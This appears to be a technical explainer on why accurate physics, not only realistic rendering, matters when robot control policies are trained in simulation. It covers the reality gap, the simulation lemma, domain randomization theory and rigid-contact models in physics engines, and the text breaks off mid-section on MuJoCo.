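# Physical fidelity in simulation for training robot control policies, and why visual realism is not enough

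## Robot training in simulation and the two meanings of realism

Robotics groups increasingly train robots in simulation before using them in the real world. They train a policy, which is a learned function, nearly always a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next action. The readings may be camera images, joint angles or fingertip forces, and the action may be a target angle for every joint. A simulation can be realistic in two senses. Its images can match what the robot's camera would see, and its objects can move, resist and collide as real ones would. A simulation can easily have one kind of realism without the other, and researchers disagree over how much each contributes to a policy that works on a physical robot.

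Developers train robots in simulation because it is cheaper, faster and safer than training on physical hardware. A physical robot wears out, needs supervision, and usually has to wait for someone to put the objects back after each attempt. NVIDIA (2025), in *Isaac Lab*, a report on its simulation framework of that name, adds that rare events such as high-speed collisions and hardware failures are hard to reproduce and put people and equipment at risk. A simulator resets at once and can run thousands of copies of a scene in parallel. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that the developers of GR00T N1, an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

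Most policies are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This can take millions of attempts, so it is often done in simulation. In imitation learning, the policy learns from demonstrations provided by a person steering the robot or by a planning program. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes as learning a mapping from observations to actions directly from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning searches for any motion that scores well, including motions that do so only because the simulator's physics is wrong, while behaviour cloning mostly inherits errors already in the demonstrations.

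### One step of a simulator

A simulated robot arm might have to push a mug across a table to a marked spot. The simulator advances the scene in small steps, typically a few thousandths of a second each. The physics engine is the part that computes motion, contact and force. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used engine, describes the order of these computations.

The policy's action arrives, say a new target angle for each joint. From the current joint positions the engine works out where every body is and lists the shapes that touch: fingertip and mug, mug and table. An actuator model then turns the action into motor forces. For most of MuJoCo's actuators the force is a linear function of the command, the position and the speed, which is enough to imitate an ordinary position servo. Next the engine computes the acceleration that would follow if nothing touched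 anything, and then solves for the contact forces that stop the finger from passing through the mug and the mug from dropping through the table. (The equations for this last part, the contact model, differ from engine to engine.) The whole balance is Newton's second law for a jointed machine:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

$M$ is the inertia of the bodies, $\dot v$ is their acceleration, and $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. $\tau$ represents the applied forces, including those from the motors, $f$ represents the contact forces, and $J^{\top}$ converts the contact forces into forces at the joints. Once the engine has computed $\dot v$, it uses it to update the velocities and positions for the next time step.

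If the policy uses a camera, a renderer then draws the scene. The renderer is a separate program whose inputs include the mug's colour but not the friction under it. The equation above does not use colour or lighting, so improving the lighting leaves every force in the scene unchanged. Isaac Lab, for example, uses PhysX to compute motion and RTX to render images, and its scene files keep visual appearance, collision geometry and physical properties as separate entries.

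### The transition function and the observation function

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey from the University of Zurich, NVIDIA and other institutions, put this loop into the standard notation for decisions under incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is everything about robot and scene that affects what happens next. The policy never sees it directly. It receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and two functions do the rest:

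$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The transition function $T$ gives the next state; it is the dynamics. The observation function $O$ gives what the sensors report. Physical fidelity is how closely simulated motion and forces match the real outcome of the same actions, so it is a property of $T$. Visual fidelity is how closely simulated images match what the robot's camera would see in the same state, which makes it a property of the camera's share of $O$. Aljalbout and colleagues define a gap for each function:

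$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

$D$ is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the averages are over the states and actions that occur in reality. The second formula compares images of the same state, so it can be zero while the first is large. In that case, after a second of pushing, the simulated mug may be two centimetres from where the real one would be, and the renderer will draw it flawlessly in the wrong place.

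Real motors and sensors respond with a delay, and the Shanghai team notes that a simulator has to include these delays in the state or in an explicit history. Otherwise, simulated commands take effect instantly and camera images are always current.

### What a perfect picture leaves out

Even if the renderer made the simulated table indistinguishable from a photograph of the real one, the policy would still have to get the mug to the mark. Several things that determine whether it succeeds are missing from the image.

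Friction is the obvious example. If the finger stops while the mug is moving at half a metre per second, the mug slides on for a distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, the ratio of sliding friction to the weight pressing down. This distance is about 6.4 cm for $\mu = 0.2$ and 3.2 cm for $\mu = 0.4$. Friction can also determine whether the mug slides or tips over. A slow, steady push at height $h$ tips a mug with a base of radius $r$ if $\mu h$ exceeds $r$. A mug with a 4 cm base radius, pushed at a height of 8 cm, slides when $\mu$ is 0.4 and falls over when $\mu$ is 0.6. A little dried coffee on the table might account for that difference in friction, and it might not be visible on camera.

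Mass drops out of both of those formulas but still affects the force required. A 350-gram mug holding 300 grams of coffee needs nearly twice the push of an empty one, though the two look alike from the side. Compliance, the give in soft or flexible parts, also matters because a rubber fingertip squashes before the mug starts to move. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that most robot simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies and joints, whereas real links bend and vibrate under load. *PhyVisGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating manipulation data, compares its simulated soft gripper with one modelled as rigid in Isaac Sim.

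According to the same survey, most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, and gears add play and further delay. If the finger is moving at half a metre per second and a stop command takes effect 50 milliseconds late, the finger travels 2.5 cm too far. The survey lists motors separately, under actuation, but their behaviour helps determine which state follows an action, so it counts as physical fidelity in the sense above.

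The last item is interaction structure, which means the separate objects, joints, collision shapes, masses and surface properties that a scene needs before a robot can act on it. If mug and table are one continuous surface, as in an unprocessed 3D scan, no push will separate them. Collision shapes cause a subtler problem. MuJoCo draws a detailed mesh of the mug as supplied, but for contact it replaces the mesh with its convex hull, the shape that tight shrink-wrap would give. This fills in the hole in the handle and the inside of the cup. The change hardly matters when a robot pushes the mug from the plain side, but a robot that ought to hook a finger through the handle can't do so unless someone has first split the mug into convex pieces. *Real-IKEA* (2026), a study of handles, knobs and hinged furniture, describes the same defect as "sealing off" the space in which a gripper could act.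 The Shanghai team gives a similar example of a photorealistic cabinet whose hinge is in the wrong place. In the team's view, the cabinet adds visual variety but nothing that a policy can practise on.

### The sim-to-real gap and the usual remedies

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot. Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, instead uses the phrase for the mismatch in transitions itself. Aljalbout and colleagues call the mismatch between the two worlds the reality gap, and they measure the resulting performance gap for a policy $\pi$ as $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the expected total reward. A policy that fails equally badly in both worlds has a performance gap of zero, so the gap means little without the real score. Aljalbout and colleagues also say in their survey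 that a simulator cannot be exact and need not be. Transfer can succeed if the policy tolerates the remaining differences. Transfer that succeeds without further training on real data is called zero-shot transfer.

The term "reality gap" goes back to evolutionary robotics, a field that in the 1990s bred robot controllers by artificial selection. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved small neural networks to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across that sensed its surroundings by infrared and ambient light. They used simulators with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that amount, then judged by eye, out of ten, how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. For obstacle avoidance, the average score was 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. The scores are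 subjective, and there were only five controllers at each level. One controller from the noiseless simulator circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot's turns varied, so it ran into things. The controller had exploited an error in its simulator that had nothing to do with camera images, since the robot used none.

Three remedies recur in the literature. System identification estimates a simulator's physical parameters from measurements of the real system. For example, engineers can push the real mug, record its path, and adjust the simulated friction until the simulated path matches. This works when the simulator's equations are correct but its parameter values are wrong, which Liu calls parametric mismatch. It cannot add effects that the equations omit, such as the flexing of a link. Domain randomization trains the policy across many randomly altered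 versions of the simulator so that reality resembles one more version. Visual randomization changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, while dynamics randomization changes masses, frictions and contact forces. Co-training trains one policy on a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations.

System identification is the only one of the three that makes the simulator itself more accurate. Domain randomization makes the policy more tolerant of the simulator's errors without correcting them, but Liu warns that if the range of variation is too wide, the policy becomes overly cautious or fails to learn.

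### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that visual realism is not enough has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that visual realism contributes little to transfer, so effort spent on it is largely wasted. The weak form is that a policy relying on contact and motion will fail on the real robot if the simulated physics is inadequate, however realistic the images are.

Rigyd's *Sim-to-real transfer* states the strong form most bluntly, calling the gap "almost entirely a physics gap, not a visual gap". Rigyd sells simulation assets and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it still grants that photorealistic rendering helps perception models. The weak form is easier to find among researchers. *Real-IKEA* calls physical fidelity a prerequisite for robust manipulation but leaves open what good images add. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and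 Open Challenges* (2026) gives a more careful version, in which a simulator is adequate if its task-critical errors stay within what the policy can tolerate. It calls for paired real-world tests to establish this and does not accept visual realism alone as evidence.

Other recent work supports the importance of visual realism. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) describes highlights and shadows as a critical, neglected factor in using simulators to evaluate policies, and *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that making training images more photorealistic raised real-world success more than improving the physics did. If the second result holds up, it counts heavily against the strong claim. The weak claim could still be true, because images could have helped more if the physics was already good enough for those tasks.

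The weak claim depends on what "adequate" means. If adequate physics is whatever physics transferred, no experiment could refute the claim. Testing it requires a measure of physical error that can be taken before the policy runs on the robot, and a named task, because the accuracy required varies enormously between tasks. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking, where the floor stays put and is easy to simulate, with hammering, where small errors in the forces between hand and hammer can ruin the technique. Some tasks may need almost no physical accuracy. Real2Render2Real copies an object's path from one video of a person, renders thousands of robot demonstrations around it, and switches collision modelling off. In the reported experiments, policies trained on those images matched policies trained on 150 demonstrations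 by people steering the real robot. The method works when success depends only on where the object travels, so it can't handle tasks in which the robot has to press or grip with the right force.

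## Theoretical results on errors in simulated physics and simulated images

A standard result in reinforcement-learning theory bounds how much an error in the transition function can reduce a policy's performance in the worst case. The bound covers errors in images as well as errors in physics, so the argument over which kind matters more depends mostly on factors that a worst-case bound does not capture.

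### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version of the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were studying how a learner should explore an unknown environment, and needed to know when a partly learned model of it was good enough to plan with. Their version limits the error in each transition probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state and prove the more compact form now in common use.

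Reality and the simulator share the same states, actions and rewards, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes a reward $t$ steps away count for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so the largest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The value $V(s)$ of a policy is its expected discounted total starting from state $s$. Let $P(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy's next state in reality is $s'$, and let $\hat P$ and $\hat V$ be the simulator's versions of $P$ and $V$. The $L_1$ distance between $P$ and $\hat P$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A distance of $\varepsilon$ means that the simulator puts a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, then

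$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. A state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The rewards agree, so

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s)\,V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big).$$

The sum containing $P-\hat P$ is the error in value from one wrong step. Because $P$ and $\hat P$ each add up to 1, subtracting a constant from $V$ does not change this sum. $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so subtracting the midpoint $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ leaves values whose absolute value is at most that midpoint. The error from one wrong step is therefore at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. The other sum is the same gap in value one step later. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap in any state, then $\Delta\le\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma\Delta$,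 and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. The simulator misplaces only half a percent of the probability at each step, but the lemma still allows a difference of almost half the achievable score.

Developers usually care about how much worse the policy that is best in the simulator performs in reality than the policy that is best in reality. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the bound, since the simulator may undervalue the policy that is best in reality and overvalue the one that is best in simulation.

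### Why the bound overstates most losses

The derivation charges the full error again at every step, even for probability that has already gone astray. At $\varepsilon=0.03$ the formula gives 148.5 out of a possible 100, which is no information at all. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap survives each step, and this leads to the exact worst case:

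$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For the same $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 33.1, and a two-state example reaches it. In one world, the robot stays in the starting state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, each step has probability $\varepsilon/2$ of moving it permanently to a state with no reward, such as when a mug rolls off the table.

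A robot can observe and correct the effects of most simulator errors. Suppose every push moves the real mug one millimetre less than the simulated one. A policy that replays 100 pushes without feedback ends up 10 cm short. A policy that uses feedback to make up a fifth of the remaining shortfall with each push settles about 5 mm behind. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) likewise argued that evolved controllers tolerate a less accurate simulator if they constantly correct themselves. Feedback helps little once the mug has tipped over, so an error about whether it slides or tips can do far more harm than an error of a few millimetres in how far it slides.

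The lemma is also pessimistic because it requires the error to be small in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over only the states and actions the policy visits. A simulator can therefore model overturned tables badly without harming a policy that never overturns one.

The $L_1$ distance is a problem for physics engines because most are deterministic. If the simulated mug stops one millimetre from where the real one stops, the two outcomes do not overlap, and the distance takes its maximum value of 2, as it would for an error of a metre. Lobel and Parr point to related bounds that avoid this problem by assuming that nearby states lead to nearby outcomes. Contact often breaks that assumption, since pushing an object at a point a few millimetres higher can make it fall instead of slide.

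### How training exploits the simulator's mistakes

The lemma applies to any policy, but training selects the policy with the highest simulated score. A policy can earn that score by being good at the task or by benefiting from a simulator error. If ten policies all have a true score of 50, and the errors in their simulated scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the highest simulated score will average nearly 58. With a thousand such policies it will average about 66, even though the selected policy's true score is still 50.

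Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimization bias and prove that it is never negative. Let $J(\theta)$ be the score of policy $\theta$ averaged over all plausible values of the physical parameters, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over $n$ sampled simulators. The bias is

$$b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_{\theta}J(\theta)\;\ge\;0.$$

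The best sampled score is at least as high as the sampled score of any policy chosen in advance, including the truly best one. The sampled score of a policy chosen in advance equals its true score on average, so the best sampled score is, on average, at least as high as the best true score. This holds even if the parameter errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Sampling more simulators shrinks the upward bias. The proof does not cover physics that every sampled simulator omits.

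Muratore and colleagues also tested the effect on two balancing machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. The policies received positions and angles but no images. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained on randomized simulators transferred in most cases.

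Learners can also exploit outright bugs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve digital organisms. In one account, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures in a physics engine that advanced motion in finite steps, with a small numerical error at each step. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts to gain speed from those errors.

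The problem persists in current robotics software. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) found that reinforcement-learning agents could succeed on simulated hinged and sliding objects even when the objects' dynamics were physically implausible. A high training score is therefore poor evidence that the physics is right. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues conjectured that the fittest simulated solutions often depend on phenomena that the simulator models badly.

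Engine errors can also penalise a sound policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audited RoboTwin, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and traced most contact errors to five tasks in which a robot places an object in a thin-walled container. When two shapes overlap, the engine pushes them apart, sometimes so hard that the object flies out. Of one policy's 44 failures on those five tasks, 40 contained a contact error, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. Even the benchmark's scripted expert, which knows every object's exact position, failed 22 times at putting a can in a basket. Thirteen of those attempts succeeded when the auditors replayed them with a limit on how the engine separates overlapping shapes. A policy trained by trial and error on that task would probably learn to avoid placements that work in reality.

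### Image errors and the same bound

None of this gives physics a special place in the mathematics. The transition probability in the lemma already includes the policy's choice of action:

$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

A policy with a camera chooses its action from an image. If the rendered image differs from the real one, $\pi(a\mid s)$ can differ between the two worlds even when $T$ is perfect. Splitting the difference between $P$ and $\hat P$ into a part due to actions and a part due to dynamics gives

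$$\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_{\text{images}}+\varepsilon_{\text{physics}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{images}}$ is the largest $L_1$ distance between the policy's action probabilities under real and simulated images of the same state. Suppose that the rewards depend only on the state and that a difference in lighting shifts half a percent of the probability to other actions. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{images}}$ is 0.01, and the lemma's bound is again 49.5. A reflection that makes the robot misjudge the handle can knock the mug over just as a wrong friction value can, and every later step inherits the result.

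Optimisation can exploit errors in simulated images too. If a renderer draws shadows slightly differently when an object is within reach, a network may learn to rely on the shadow and ignore the object. The bounds alone don't justify spending money on physics before rendering, so any justification has to come from a difference between errors in physics and errors in images.

### Textures, friction and tasks without a camera

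One proposed difference between visual and physical errors is that changing the friction may change the correct action, while changing a texture does not. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes the visual case. An image $o(x,e)$ depends on relevant properties $x$, such as an object's position, and on independent, irrelevant properties $e$, such as texture and lighting. If the correct output does not depend on $e$, training across many random values of $e$ encourages the network to ignore it, so the simulator does not need to reproduce the real table's wood grain. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

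Randomizing friction, by contrast, can change which action is correct. Suppose the finger has to release the mug so that it slides 6.4 cm and stops on the mark. On a table with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the release speed should be 0.5 metres per second, and on one with a coefficient of 0.4, it should be about 0.71. No single speed brings the mug within a centimetre of the mark on both tables, so the policy has to find out the friction or accept misses. *Real-IKEA* argues that training with calibrated resistance and accurate handle shapes changes a policy's whole strategy, so that it grips using the handle's geometry instead of depending on friction.

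Friction sometimes has no effect on the right action. A slow push at a height of 5 cm slides the mug from the earlier example without tipping it at friction coefficients of both 0.4 and 0.6, so a cautious policy could ignore the difference. Appearance can also determine the right action. A robot that sorts mugs by colour needs the colours to be right, and a wet sheen on the table is a sign that the mug will slide further. A developer who randomizes the sheen independently of the friction removes that cue. The useful distinction is whether a property changes the right action, as friction often does and texture usually does not.

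A second proposed asymmetry is that every robot task involves dynamics, because actions always have consequences, but some tasks need no camera. The policies for Muratore and colleagues' balancing machines received no images, and Jakobi remarks that there is little point in modelling the colour of objects for a robot that carries only sonar. But a task's dynamics may be so simple that any physics engine simulates them accurately, while success depends almost entirely on finding the object in the image. The asymmetry therefore shows that visual realism is sometimes irrelevant, but not that accurate physics is always hard to achieve or always decisive.

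### What still images leave undetermined

A stronger argument for physical fidelity involves two worlds that look exactly alike. The same mug stands on the same table in the same light, but the friction coefficient is 0.2 in one world and 0.4 in the other. A policy that sees one still image receives the same input in both worlds and must respond in the same way. Since the required release speeds differ, it misses in at least one of them. Better rendering cannot help, because the images are already identical and fit both friction values.

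For the same reason, a developer cannot settle the friction by matching photographs, and has to measure it or guess it from the material.

Robots see video, so a policy that remembers its last push can estimate the friction from how quickly the mug stopped and adjust the next push. Once the finger lets go, the mug decelerates at $\mu g$. If released at half a metre per second, it stops after about a quarter of a second at $\mu=0.2$ and after half that time at $\mu=0.4$. At 30 frames per second, that is roughly eight frames against four, an easy difference to see.

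This reply is correct, and it limits the argument to still images. However, the information about friction is in the motion. If the mug in a simulated video stops in the right frame after the same push, the video has the right dynamics for that push. This is physical fidelity as defined earlier, even if the picture is crude. A definition of visual realism that requires correct motion therefore includes the physics.

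Video is also not enough to determine some properties, such as mass, because doubling every mass and every force in a scene leaves the motion unchanged. To tell a full mug from an empty one, the robot needs to measure force, perhaps from its motor currents. It also needs a chance to make a test push, which a task consisting of a single throw does not allow.

### Simulating only what the decision needs

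The preceding arguments show that some physical errors matter, but Jakobi argued that a simulator needs to model only a few interactions between robot and world, and those only roughly. In what he called a minimal simulation, the designer models the interactions that are sufficient for the task and randomizes everything else from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on anything else scores unreliably and is selected against. The designer also varies the modelled interactions slightly, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in them. This variation has to change between trials, because controllers can learn to exploit noise that is always present.

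Jakobi tried this on the Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot had to remember which side a lamp had shone from and turn that way at the junction. His simulation took about 300 lines of code, ignored momentum and contained no junction. The virtual robot drove down an endless corridor and was then moved instantly to the middle of a second one, at right angles to the first. There, its sensors returned random readings for the part of the wall where the opening should have been. The real robot chose correctly in all 60 trials.

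In a second experiment, he used a camera-guided robot that had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different frequencies. The simulated images were far from photorealistic. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, pixels on the black walls had values from 0 to 13, pixels on either shape had values of 14 or 15, and pixels on the floor or ceiling could have any value. The real robot succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved directly on the real robot failed completely under the flashing lamps.

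These results are evidence against the need for detailed images or detailed physics. They also show how much depends on the designer's judgement. Jakobi safely left momentum out for the Khepera but added it for the second robot because that robot was heavy. Neither robot had to handle an object, and a designer might struggle to list in advance every interaction that matters when a hand turns a key. Jakobi left open whether future robots would need interactions too complex for the method. Too much randomness can also prevent learning, and in the triangle task the first type of network he tried never evolved into a reliable controller.

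Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same idea a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of a state by repeated Bellman updates, which replace the current estimate $v(s)$ with

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in a chosen set. A simulator that stops the mug three millimetres from its true resting place can still be value equivalent to the real world if both positions have the same value. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) observes that conventional model learning ignores how the model will be used, so effort may go into modelling irrelevant parts of the environment. This applies to unnecessary physical detail as much as to visual detail.

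The equivalence holds only for policies in the chosen set. An optimizer that moves outside the set, towards behavior like that of the twitching swimmers, may reach states whose value in the model differs from their value in reality. A simplified simulator is therefore safest when the developer restricts what the policy can do or randomizes whatever the simplification got wrong.

### What theory says about domain randomization

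*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines when randomized training can work without real data. It treats the simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds, which might differ in friction, for example, and assumes that reality is one of them. Ideal randomized training produces the policy with the best average score across the set. The paper measures the gap between this policy and the best possible policy for the real world over a task of $H$ steps.

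Their proof compares the randomized policy with a simple alternative that takes some steps to identify which world it is in and then acts accordingly. If this alternative loses at most $C$ in any world, the randomized policy does at least as well on average, so its losses across all $M$ worlds add up to at most $MC$. Its loss in the real world is therefore also at most $MC$. If every pair of worlds behaves noticeably differently for at least one action in one state, the gap grows no faster than $\log^3 H$. Otherwise it grows roughly as $\sqrt H$, and Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on $\sqrt H$ in the worst case. Either way, the average loss per step approaches zero as the task gets longer.

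The guarantee requires a policy with memory, because the policy can infer friction only from the results of earlier actions, which supports the reply about video. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Otherwise, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. Breaking a mug violates this condition because the robot can't undo the damage, whereas it may be able to push a misplaced mug back after a bad attempt.

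The randomized set must also include the real system, and draws close to it must not be too rare. For continuous parameters, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real values. Making the ranges of three independent parameters ten times wider can reduce that probability by a factor of a thousand. This may help explain Liu's warning about overly wide randomization, although the bound describes a worst case and does not predict a particular robot's performance. Like system identification, randomizing parameters cannot add effects that the engine's equations omit. Chen and colleagues note that engineers usually build and calibrate a reasonably close simulator before they randomize it. Their theorems also assume that the policy observes the true state, so they cover dynamics but not camera images.

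A simulator that is too inaccurate for zero-shot transfer may still be useful if the robot can continue learning in reality. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves this for low-rank decision processes, in which a few underlying features determine the transitions. In simulation, the robot learns how to explore, and it then learns the task from real experience. The number of real samples it needs grows only polynomially with problem size, an exponential improvement over transferring the simulated policy directly or learning without a simulator.

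## How physics engines compute contact

When a simulated mug slides too far or a can flies out of a basket, the error is in how the physics engine models contact. Free motion is easier to compute. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), a survey and benchmark of simulation methods, reports that computing a humanoid's acceleration without contact takes a few microseconds. Contact is harder because its laws contain discontinuities, and most engines replace at least one of those laws with something easier to solve.

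### The laws of rigid contact

Most robotics engines advance velocities in fixed time steps. Over a step of length $\Delta t$, the equation of motion from the start of this reference becomes

$$M(v^{+}-v)=(\tau-c)\,\Delta t+J^{\top}f\,\Delta t,$$

where $v$ and $v^{+}$ are the velocities before and after the step. Both $v^{+}$ and the contact forces $f$ are unknown, so the engine needs further conditions. For each contact point, let $\phi$ be the gap between the two surfaces and $f_N$ the force pressing them apart. The non-penetration law, or Signorini condition, has three parts:

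$$\phi\ge 0,\qquad f_N\ge 0,\qquad \phi\, f_N=0.$$

Bodies may not overlap, surfaces may push but not pull, and a force may act only where the gap is closed.

Coulomb's law limits the sideways force $f_T$ to a multiple of the normal force:

$$\|f_T\|\le\mu f_N.$$

Drawn in three dimensions, the permitted forces fill a cone with its tip at the contact point, and a larger friction coefficient $\mu$ makes the cone wider. While the contact sticks, the force can lie anywhere in the cone. Once it slides, friction takes its largest permitted value and points directly against the sliding velocity $v_T$, a rule known as the maximum dissipation principle:

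$$f_T=-\mu f_N\frac{v_T}{\|v_T\|}.$$

These laws make motion change abruptly. A finger exerts no force on a mug until they touch, and then it can exert any force up to what the motors supply. Friction reverses at full strength when the sliding direction reverses. Each contact can be separating, sticking or sliding, so eight contact points allow 6,561 combinations. The correct combination depends on the velocities that the engine is trying to compute. The full set of conditions is called a nonlinear complementarity problem. It is not convex, so a solver has no general guarantee of finding a solution, and there may be several.

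### A sliding block

Suppose a one-kilogram block slides across a level table at 0.5 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The gap between block and table is zero and the normal force equals the block's weight, 9.81 newtons, so a friction force of 2.94 newtons opposes the motion. Each one-millisecond step reduces the block's speed by about 0.003 metres per second. The block stops after about 170 steps, having travelled 4.2 cm. With a coefficient of 0.4, it stops after 3.2 cm.

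If the real friction coefficient is 0.4 and the simulator uses 0.3, the simulated block slides about 1 cm too far. As with the mug, an image of the resting block would not show the error.

The time step also adds error. Engines usually update the position with the velocity from the end of the step, so this block stops about 0.25 mm short with a one-millisecond step and 2.5 mm short with a ten-millisecond step. Both errors are smaller than the one from the wrong friction coefficient.

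### Which law each engine gives up

Le Lidec and colleagues classify rigid-contact models by the laws they preserve. The engines below are those their survey associates with each model, though several engines now offer more than one model.

| Contact model | Engines | No force across a gap | Round friction cone | Friction directly opposes sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Yes | No | No |
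| Convex (cone complementarity) | MuJoCo, Drake | No | Yes | Yes |
| RaiSim's own model | RaiSim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nonlinear complementarity | Mostly research solvers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Linear complementarity solvers replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, which makes every condition linear. The common algorithm, projected Gauss-Seidel, handles one contact at a time. It computes the force that would satisfy that contact if the forces at all the others stayed the same, then clips the result to the pyramid. It repeats this pass over all the contacts until the forces settle or it runs out of iterations.

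The pyramid makes friction depend on direction. A square cross-section that just encloses the circle allows 41% more friction at its corners, and the maximum dissipation principle drives sliding forces towards those corners. If the block sets off at 10 degrees to one of the pyramid's axes, the sideways part of its velocity reaches zero first, and the block stops about 6 mm to one side of where it should. Le Lidec and colleagues saw the same kind of drift in a simulated cube that should have slid in a straight line. Adding sides to the pyramid reduces the bias but requires more computation.

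The convex model keeps the round cone but does not strictly enforce non-penetration. The engine can then find the forces by minimising a bowl-shaped function, for which reliable algorithms exist. But a sliding contact acquires a small separating velocity, and the two bodies push on each other across a gap of $\Delta t\,\mu\|v_T\|$. For the block, the gap is 0.15 mm with one-millisecond steps and 1.5 mm with ten-millisecond steps. The effect vanishes when sliding stops. In Le Lidec and colleagues' test, it made a sliding cube bounce and lose energy at the wrong rate.

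RaiSim restores the non-penetration law for sliding contacts, but its friction no longer points exactly against the motion, and the test cube slid faster than it should have. Its solver also has to assume that each contact will stick, slide or separate, and can get stuck on a wrong assumption. RaiSim was still among the first simulators whose policies transferred to real four-legged robots, so a known violation of the contact laws does not by itself prevent transfer.

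### Why objects creep in MuJoCo

MuJoCo goes a step beyond the basic convex model and makes every contact slightly soft. It chooses the contact forces that solve

$$\min_{f\in K}\ \tfrac12 f^{\top}(A+R)f+f^{\top}(a_u-a_r).$$

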